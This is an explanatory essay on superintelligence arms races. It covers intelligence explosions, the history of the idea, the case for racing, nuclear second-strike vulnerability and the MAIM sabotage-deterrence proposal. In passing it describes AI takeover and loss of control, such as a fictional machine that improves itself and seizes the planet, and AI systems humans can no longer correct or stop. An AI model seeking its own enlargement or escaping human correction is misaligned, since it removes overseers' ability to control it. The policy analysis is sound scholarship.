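# Arms races over superintelligence: could a defence build-up set off or shape an intelligence explosion?

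## The scenario and the ideas behind it

An arms race over superintelligence is a competition among states to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, or to prepare for a rival that has built it. Computer scientists and economists have asked how fast AI could improve once AI does the improving, and scholars of international relations have long asked why states that want only to be safe end up arming against one another. Both questions arise if a government concludes that superintelligence is within reach, or that a rival already has it, and responds by rapidly expanding its military and security capacity, including chips, data centres, energy, AI research, robots and weapons. Unlike past defence build-ups, this one would include computing power and research that also produce better AI, so it might hasten the arrival of the technology that prompted it.

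### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single system that could draft a contract, trace the fault in a program and plan a supply convoy, each about as well as a professional, would roughly qualify. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but only at chess; a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in weapons design, diplomacy and writing its own code. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above people as people do above frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast timelines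 have shortened considerably since then. Many specialists now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists.

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Suppose that a laboratory takes twelve months to produce a new model, that this model does the laboratory's research twice as fast, and that each successor doubles the pace again. The next models then take six months, three months and six weeks. The time each round takes is called the generation time, and it shrinks during an explosion. Real research need not speed up like this, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible in the AI engineering that AI coding agents now do. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought that, once AI outperformed humans at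 most tasks, there was at least an even chance of technology advancing over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

Writers use the word "singularity" in two senses. Loosely, it means the period of runaway technological change that an intelligence explosion would bring. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and people have to discard their models of what comes next. In growth models, the strict meaning is growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. The imaginary laboratory would reach such a date if its sequence of twelve months, six months, three months and so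 on never ended, because infinitely many generations would fit into twenty-four months. A laboratory that doubled its ability once a year would also improve without limit, but its ability would still be finite on every date. Physical limits would stop any real process well short of infinity, so a person can reject the strict singularity and still expect the loose one.

The security dilemma, an idea from the study of war, arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. A state might build a missile shield only to protect its cities. Its neighbour, whose safety depends on being able to retaliate, finds its own missiles less effective and builds more, and the first state then enlarges the shield. AI could produce the same spiral, because the chips a government installs to defend its networks would work equally well for breaking into someone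 else's. Outsiders can count planes and missiles, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is hard to count, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A prudent rival therefore has to guess, and will guess high. In its pure form, the dilemma assumes that every state would be content with safety. If one of them wants to dominate, its neighbours are right to be alarmed, and reassurance will not help.

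### What a state might discover

Talk of a state "discovering" superintelligence can cover three different events. In the mildest, officials come to believe that superintelligence is attainable. Nobody has it yet, and the belief doesn't depend on an enemy being close to it. The natural response is to invest over several years in chips, power stations, a national laboratory and scholarships. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, referring to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission was responding to a belief about the future, and a government that acts on such a belief still has time to debate safety, allies and cost.

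A government that learns a rival is close to superintelligence has less time to respond and may consider options other than investment. It might steal the rival's work, sabotage it, or consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to answer an imminent assault. States have gone to war for this reason before. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless computing, though they think the danger would rise sharply if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Turchin and Denkenberger warn in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a team that learns of a rival's self-improving AI may start its own before it is ready. Reports of a rival's breakthrough could also be false, since satellites cannot photograph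 an algorithm, and a false report would prompt much the same crash programme as a correct one.

Possession means that the state has the system itself, either because its own laboratories built it or because it took over a company's. The AI can now do much of the planning and design for the build-up, and the government might direct it to secure networks, invent weapons and run robots that build factories and more robots. Very fast growth in physical output of this kind, with little human labour, is called an industrial explosion. The government would have strong reasons to hide what it had and to act before others caught up. It could also suffer loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them, while still believing that it owned a weapon.

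By the time a state has superintelligence, an intelligence explosion has probably already happened or is under way. A build-up at that point could prolong or direct the explosion, but is very unlikely to have started it. Whether a build-up could set off runaway progress is therefore mainly a question about governments responding to beliefs or alarming news about superintelligence.

### From belief to explosion

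In this scenario, officials come to believe that superintelligence is near and begin a build-up. Rivals cannot tell whether the build-up is defensive, so they respond with their own, and each government takes the other's response as proof that it was right to start. Several countries move money, chips, electricity and scientists into AI research at the same time. If the resulting AI can do a growing share of that research, progress accelerates, which gives every government more reason for alarm.

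Any link in this chain can fail. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who lack concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A build-up may go into ships and shells, which do nothing for AI. Rivals may not join in, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. New money may only raise the price of the same chips and the same few researchers. In the 1980s the chain stopped partway. The American government saw Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a challenge to its technological lead, and in 1983 it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort towards machine intelligence on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion. Britain funded its own programme. Belief, build-up and response were all present, but the machines of the time could not do AI research, and no intelligence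 explosion followed.

Even if the whole chain held, the build-up could have affected the explosion in different ways. It would have set the explosion off if none would have happened without it. If commercial laboratories were going to produce an explosion in 2033 and the build-up produced it in 2029, the build-up brought it forward. Shaping an explosion means influencing who holds the resulting systems, what their makers train them to do, how carefully anyone tests them and who else knows they exist. A government could shape an explosion heavily while delaying it, for example by taking over a company's project, classifying it and turning it towards weapons. Tomasik (2013) described a version of this in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. Competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI, which is bad for safety, but they would not share what they learned about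 improving it either, and he thought the net effect unclear.

Vinge held that the singularity will happen if it is technically possible, so no government can be its full cause. He thought people still set the initial conditions. He compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and conceded that it may not be clear beforehand which nudge would guide it well.

### How the idea developed

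The idea that an arms race might end in runaway machine intelligence is older than most technical work on AI. In 1959 the publishing house of Poland's Ministry of National Defence released *The Investigation*, a detective novel by the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which a statistician explains where the nuclear race must lead. The statistician argues that once each side can destroy the other with missiles in about twenty minutes, weapons have reached their limit, and the only thing left to improve is the command staff's thinking. Human brains cannot be improved, so both sides automate their headquarters. A chess machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so each side needs a bigger machine than its enemy's.

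In the passage that Turchin and Denkenberger translate at length, the consequences then spread beyond the army. A bigger machine needs more information about the society it defends, and its instructions come to cover things like steel production. A parliament that stops to debate the machine's requests for money gives the other side a lead, so parliaments lose their say. At each new stage, the machine first demands its own enlargement. In the end, two ever-growing brains face each other across the ocean and use the human race as pawns. The statistician would accept agreement on any terms to avoid this, and considers even ruin a lesser evil. Heller (2022), in *The Investigation by Stanisław Lem*, dates the book's English translation to 1974.

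Lem's machines grow because frightened governments pay for them. They do not design their successors; that idea came from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

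Later writers often quote Good's definition but leave out his opening sentence, which says that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. In an extract published by Gizmodo, James Barrat attributes this urgency to Good's conviction that only better thinking could solve some of the problems people faced, including the nuclear arms race. Good thus saw building the machine quickly as a way out of an arms race, whereas Lem had seen the arms race as what forces people to hurry. Fiction soon combined an arms race with a self-improving machine. Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI, lists Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers and one of the machines improves itself until it takes control of the planet.

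Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center that rivalry was one reason superhuman intelligence was inevitable. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it, because each advance in automation brings such a compelling competitive advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. Vinge offered little evidence for this claim and did not discuss how states had actually behaved towards dangerous technologies. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

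Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong treated the subject more systematically in a 2009 conference paper on arms control and intelligence explosions and in a 2011 extended abstract. The philosopher David Chalmers had observed that humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion but choose not to. Shulman and Armstrong replied that fear of a rival could remove that restraint. They described a state that launches an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain some months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then deliberately starts an explosion so that rivals only slightly behind in time fall many technological generations behind. They also described how such AI differs from nuclear weapons. It could cause a catastrophe during development, whereas a bomb is dangerous chiefly when someone uses it. AI research is also harder to inspect, because it needs only skilled people and computing hardware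 rather than rare materials and large plants. On this account, states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear arms, but more trouble agreeing how to do it.

Tomasik raised a friend's worry that describing the race might help to start it. He supported it with a conversation that Chalmers had reported from West Point, the US Army's academy. Cadets and staff there agreed that their government would not try to prevent the creation of AI beyond the human level, since a ban would only raise the chance that a foreign power created it first. Tomasik still thought open discussion was fairly safe. He reasoned that governments that consider the matter decades ahead can see that there is time to negotiate, and are less likely to panic and build up their own defences. This argument assumes that such AI is decades away, so the shorter forecasts of recent years weaken it.

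There are four main views on what a state in this position should do. Some want their own side to get there first because superintelligence could confer a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Others would deter any bid for sole control by threatening to sabotage it, though a related group prefers resilience, which would let a state withstand a rival's lead. Critics of racing hold that it defeats itself, because the advantage that makes the race worth winning also provokes attack, and racing leaves too little time to prevent loss of control. Some of these critics want a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing AI above a stated level. Sceptics think the race is exaggerated and fear that belief in it will make it real. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how much state money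 and chips would speed up research that AI itself performs, whether a lead would last long enough to matter, and whether rivals could see it coming and stop it. The four camps also differ on whether rivalry leads governments to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse, how far officials in a crisis behave as the theories predict, and whether AI that a state develops in secret for its defence would turn out worse than AI from an open laboratory.

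## The case for getting there first

People who want their own side to reach superintelligence first believe that whoever has it will be able to overrule everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of this view in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He urges the United States and its democratic allies to win by a wide margin. A Chinese official who accepted his account of the technology could conclude that China should do the same.

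### A century of weapons in under a decade

Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, and have them work on weapons day and night. He thinks they could make a century's worth of progress in military technology in less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision bombing.

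His main evidence that such a gap wins wars is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, in prepared positions, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years and credits the result to guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, none of them miraculous. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create an equally wide gap, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

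He also expects an industrial explosion and thinks economic growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible. An economy growing at 30% a year grows to about fourteen times its original size in a decade, while one growing at 3% grows by about a third. The faster-growing economy could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

A nuclear-armed rival could still threaten the leader's cities, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner disarm such a rival. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would slip in and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

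Aschenbrenner also doubts that the United States could avoid the contest by declining to compete. He thinks China has a clear path to catching up once its leaders take AGI seriously. It can make adequate chips, it has added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms it lacks. A dictator with superintelligence could staff the police and army with robots that never disobey, and so avoid the coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships. Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty because, if a lead of months were decisive, any signatory could win by cheating for a few months, and each would know it.

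His strongest argument concerns safety. He accepts that an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous and that the people running it might have to stop partway, perhaps for six months, to make sure they could still control their systems. A country two years ahead could do that, but one only two months ahead would press on for fear of its rival. Once an American victory was plain, he would have the United States offer China and others a deal in which they accepted limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. This is a serious argument for anyone convinced that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, because refusing to race would then mean losing or a close finish. But it depends on the leader using its lead for safety and on its rivals letting it get that far ahead.

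Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the same case later in 2024, proposing that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that backed it. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, credits Amodei's essay and Aschenbrenner's with doing the most to spread the idea of a race for dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's version from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such slogans leave out how a lead in AI would become power over other states.

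### How months become decades

Shulman and Armstrong had described the mechanism in 2011. Suppose two states are six months apart in AI. At the usual pace of research, this gap matters little, because the state behind can defend itself with slightly older weapons, including nuclear ones. Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to take over research, and the leader's research speeds up. The rival's AI reaches the same point six months later, and its research speeds up too. The rival is still six months behind, but that gap now represents far more research.

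The faster research goes, the more a given lead is worth. If research runs at 10 times its normal speed, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary research, a gap that great powers have often tolerated. At 50 times, it is worth 25 years, which is about how far ahead of Iraq Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition was in the Gulf War. Shulman and Armstrong thought a state would be much more likely to disarm a nuclear rival safely if it were many generations of weapons ahead than if it were only one ahead.

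The example assumes a constant speed. If research kept accelerating, the gap would widen even after the rival had begun its own explosion. If discoveries became harder to find and research slowed, the gap would shrink back towards half a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the advocates' belief that, beyond some point, a leader could hold or extend its advantage indefinitely. The multiplication alone is not enough for that. The leader would need research that never stopped accelerating, or the will to use a temporary advantage to hold its rival back.

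To gauge how long a lead a state might have, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Even with spies inside the American programme, the Soviet Union took four years to follow. The gaps between AI developers are smaller. Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), and at greater length in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that a large AI lead could undo nuclear deterrence. In the second, he puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse.

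### From designs to weapons

Coalition troops in 1991 already had better weapons and had trained with them. A design 25 years ahead of its time can't win battles until someone has tested it, built it in quantity and taught people or robots to use it. Pimpale accepts this difficulty, writing that even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up a weapons programme because it would be waiting for people to run experiments and report the results. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the general rule that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part used to take.

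The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of a six-month lead at different speeds. It assumes that a new weapon normally takes ten years, five for research and design and five for testing, production and training, and that work on each generation begins when the previous one enters service.

| Speed of research and design | Speed of testing, production and training | Time from idea to weapon in service | Generations of weapons ahead |
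|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10 years | 0.05 |
| 10 times | Normal | 5.5 years | 0.09 |
| 50 times | Normal | 5.1 years | 0.1 |
| 50 times | 10 times | 7 months | 0.8 |
| 50 times | 50 times | 10 weeks | 2.5 |

If research runs at 50 times its normal speed and nothing else changes, the leader's designs are 25 years ahead, but its deployed weapons are only a tenth of a generation ahead. These figures are crude because real programmes overlap. But the leader's deployed weapons can be several generations ahead only if factories and training speed up nearly as much as research does, so Aschenbrenner's case depends on robot factories as well as automated scientists.

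Software largely escapes this limit. A cyberweapon needs no factory, and a state could immediately use better AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already holds. Aschenbrenner suggests that hacking by the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries before anyone had built new hardware. Pimpale's scenario relies more on satellites and interceptors, and he estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. That is several times the seven-month lead he thinks the United States has today, so by his estimates the lead would first have to grow. He thinks it might, since a country with better AI could use it to improve its AI faster.

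### Theft and copying

A rival may not stay behind for the full six months. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or a trained model itself, and start its own intelligence explosion. Miles Brundage makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps et al., 2025), a volume of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from being able to reliably protect themselves against sophisticated state attackers. Other states would therefore stay close behind, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to run what they stole.

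China might even prefer this position. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which Chinese leaders let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the work and put it to better use. Similarly, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

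Theft would narrow a lead but might not end it. In the example with research at 50 times normal speed, a rival that stole the leader's model after one month, and had the chips to run it, would be about four years of research behind instead of 25. It would still lack the leader's factories and any weapon designs it had not stolen. Pimpale suspects that AI laboratories have stayed level largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them, and that this could stop once governments treat those secrets as a matter of national security. If so, the short leads of recent years are a poor guide to a race run by states.

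### The nuclear obstacle

How decisive a lead must be depends on what a state wants to do with it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state overpower others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at its mercy. A strategic monopoly requires disabling rivals' second strike, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat this ability to disable the second strike as the test of a decisive military advantage. They add that the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did.

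James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks even superintelligence would probably fail the test. In his chapter of the RAND volume, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it very hard to invade. Fearon compares earlier conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

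To escape this, a state would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every weapon sent in reply. Fearon doubts that it could do either. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no full rehearsal, so nobody could reliably estimate the odds. If a general makes a choice by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict it. A defender can also make the attacker's task harder with decoys and new ways of delivering a bomb, many of which do not require advanced AI.

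Submarines are the hardest target. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the problem in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that combining new technologies could make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously.

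Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines from decoys. Fearon relays a suggestion that the great powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy hunters. The attacker has to find every boat at once, because a single one may carry up to 200 warheads. But for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks this advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

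Missiles on large trucks look easier to find. States already collect more images and intercepts than their analysts can read, and machine learning excels at tasks like picking out a known type of vehicle. Defenders can respond cheaply with netting over roads, dummy vehicles and movement at night. Pimpale replies that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so concealment protects a state only if it has had warning. This weakens arguments that assume an alert defender. A frightened government could keep its launchers on the move, but that would lead to more accidents.

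Missile defence is difficult and expensive because interceptors must pick out warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound from among decoys that cost far less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale replies that these are today's prices, and that AI could make design and manufacture cheap enough for an ordinary defence budget to cover enormous numbers of interceptors. But rivals would have years to watch the system being built. Fearon adds that missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by undersea drone or smuggled in cargo.

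Cyberattacks on the systems that carry launch orders are harder to judge from outside. Winter-Levy thinks they are the most plausible way for AI to threaten a state's nuclear command systems, and that they might delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons. But states have prepared for their forces losing contact with commanders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

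### If defenders cannot keep up

An attacker could combine several methods. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that missile defence need only deal with the weapons that survive a first strike, and that a strike on the enemy's leaders and command systems could give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for those weapons. Some strategists would also accept imperfect protection. American policy has long included "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic specialists reply that a tenth of Russia's arsenal would still be devastating. Better sensors cannot settle this dispute, because it is about how much loss a government would accept.

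Winter-Levy and Lalwani see the greatest danger in AI progress turning into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Defenders have had decades to build quieter submarines and deeper bunkers. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a state could briefly gain an advantage before its rivals reacted. Rivals would notice sensors spreading across the oceans, but they might miss a sudden improvement in how a state analysed data it already had. Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and political willingness to act to lag behind the technology. The president would have to risk the country on an untested claim that a machine had found every enemy weapon.

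Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can say what it would be able to do. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas wondering how humans might beat them. Fearon anticipates this objection in his chapter. If AI may do anything that physics allows, he writes, no policy offers protection, and racing makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. His reply weakens any argument for racing that relies on unlimited powers, but it does not show that such powers are impossible.

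A leader might also get much of what it wanted without breaking deterrence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that nuclear threats are credible only over vital interests, so a state with AGI could win proxy wars with conventional forces. They conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further and treats nuclear weapons as a way to buy time. China could use that time because it has its own AI industry, and the United States would probably fail to disarm China. Russia has almost no capacity to compete in AI and could decline until it was vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to subdue.

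The claim that a lead would let the United States dominate China is therefore weaker than Aschenbrenner suggested, though an AI lead could still matter enormously to states without the means to follow. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear states that felt threatened by such a lead to hand launch authority to lower ranks or build systems that fire automatically, and either step would raise the risk of an accidental launch.

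### Would moving faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps also favours speed, but for a different reason, and she does not want any country to dominate. In her chapter in the RAND volume, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming, cannot tell how close their rivals are and assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate.

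Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises easier to manage. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or economic sanctions, and rivals who ran their simulations on shared protocols might agree on the likely results of a given move. This depends on each side seeing roughly what the other is doing. Kreps assumes moderate openness, with published evaluations and visible signs such as computing capacity and energy use. She recognises that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not.

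The case for getting there first is weakest on openness. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories sealed against spies, so a race on his terms would be both fast and secret, the combination Kreps fears. The RAND volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure itself makes openness less likely. Brundage believes the problem is the pace, because it leads companies and states to cut corners on safety. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On the shorter timelines that many specialists now expect, the uncertain period would be brief even without extra haste.

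Speed also leaves defenders less time. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that nuclear states confident in their second strike seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. A sprint that shook this confidence would make them more likely to do so. Uncertainty might also continue after AGI arrived because, as CNAS notes, its emergence may not be a distinct or observable event. If an intelligence explosion followed, each side would be guessing how far beyond AGI the other had gone.

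### What would count as evidence

States can test the parts of a disarming strike, though not the whole, without starting a war. A navy could find out whether AI lets it consistently locate all of its own submarines in exercises that include decoys. A missile defence programme could measure whether the cost of an interceptor is falling towards the cost of a decoy. Fearon's position would be much harder to hold if several such tests succeeded at once against opponents who were free to adapt, while failure after years of rapid AI progress would support it.

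Weapons production would also provide evidence. If countries with the best AI began taking weapons from design to service in months, at scale, the speed-up would have spread beyond the laboratory. If AI systems kept improving while procurement still took years, a six-month lead would matter little on the battlefield. The time rivals take to match each advance is also informative, particularly once laboratories tighten their security. A lag that stayed at six months or less would suggest that copying works, while one that grew as AI took over research would be a sign of the process Shulman and Armstrong described.

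History suggests that military superiority does not easily bring dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, though it had no superintelligence to make the attempt easy. Mateusz points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where vastly superior American forces failed to impose a government. But those cases concern ruling a country, and a state that could disarm its rivals might be content with their obedience on a few matters.

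Advocates of racing could also say what they are racing towards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions what a decisive advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would take. It suggests that a project aiming at one specific strategic capability might be much safer than one that builds superintelligence first and looks for the advantage afterwards. Naming the capability would also give outsiders something to check. CNAS wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the main performance thresholds of the most advanced systems. This would reveal a growing lead in AI, but not necessarily a leap in software that made existing sensors far more useful, and the rival put at risk by that leap might learn of it last.

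## The case for deterring rivals by sabotage, and the case for resilience

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued in March 2025 that no great power would stand by while a rival pulled ahead in the race to superintelligence. They expected rivals to sabotage any serious bid for sole control, and they proposed that governments build a policy of deterrence on that expectation. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have meant its own ruin.

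### Why a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage

A rival's superintelligence project threatens a state that has fallen behind, whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to overpower everyone else, as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. If it loses control, the system endangers every country, including the rival's allies. Either way, the state that is behind would need to act before the project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises of good behaviour would not help, since Russia would not trust the United States to use a superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

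The argument depends more on the gap between states' AI capabilities than on how capable any one state's AI is. One defender of MAIM conceded this in a comment on a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. If two states were confident of staying close, neither would have much reason to attack. That confidence could vanish if one of them began an "intelligence recursion", the proposal's term for AI research that AI carries out on its own, rather than people using AI. A head start of a few months might then grow into a commanding lead. Hendrycks and Khoja also most fear a loss of control at that stage, because people would be supervising the work least.

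Today's AI projects are also easy to damage. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Laboratory security is weak, as Aschenbrenner and Brundage described, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A saboteur might begin with espionage and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. The proposal asks governments to set out such an escalation ladder in advance, because each step gives the target a chance to stop.

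Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation, but it is both. The forecast is that states will sabotage a rival's bid because they have the means and the motive. The recommendation is that they preserve this mutual vulnerability by leaving their own data centres unfortified, discussing with rivals what would provoke an attack, and accepting inspections. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's supporters call on the United States to make its own threat clear. Sabotage is one part of a wider plan that also includes staying competitive and keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better checks.

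### What deterrence would need

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests MAIM against standard deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He starts with the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. The forbidden act is a large military attack, which would be obvious, and the threatened costs are American intervention and severe economic damage. From such cases he draws seven conditions for deterrence to work. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line, and the deterrer must be able to see the line and explain it. The deterrer must also have believable means and will to carry out the threat. The threatened cost must outweigh the gains, and the target must care about costs.

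Wildeford and Delaney made a similar list of seven features of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable line, radar and satellites reveal it, and everyone knows who launched. Enough weapons survive to retaliate, the retaliation gets through, and the weapons do not launch themselves. Both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that AI clearly lacks four of these features (a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

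Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standard of MAD. MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it finishes, and they liken it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. On this view, attribution matters little, because a laboratory that expects its work to fail has less reason to begin, whoever interferes. This is a fair reply about the basic threat of sabotage. But the steps on the escalation ladder are also meant as warnings, and a government can't heed a warning without knowing who sent it and why. An open strike would be easy to trace, but the covert steps at the bottom of the ladder would not.

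### Seeing the line in time

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks a line outsiders can monitor. AI improves broadly, so a model built to write ordinary software also becomes better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often make it much more capable after the main training run by giving it tools and further instruction. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

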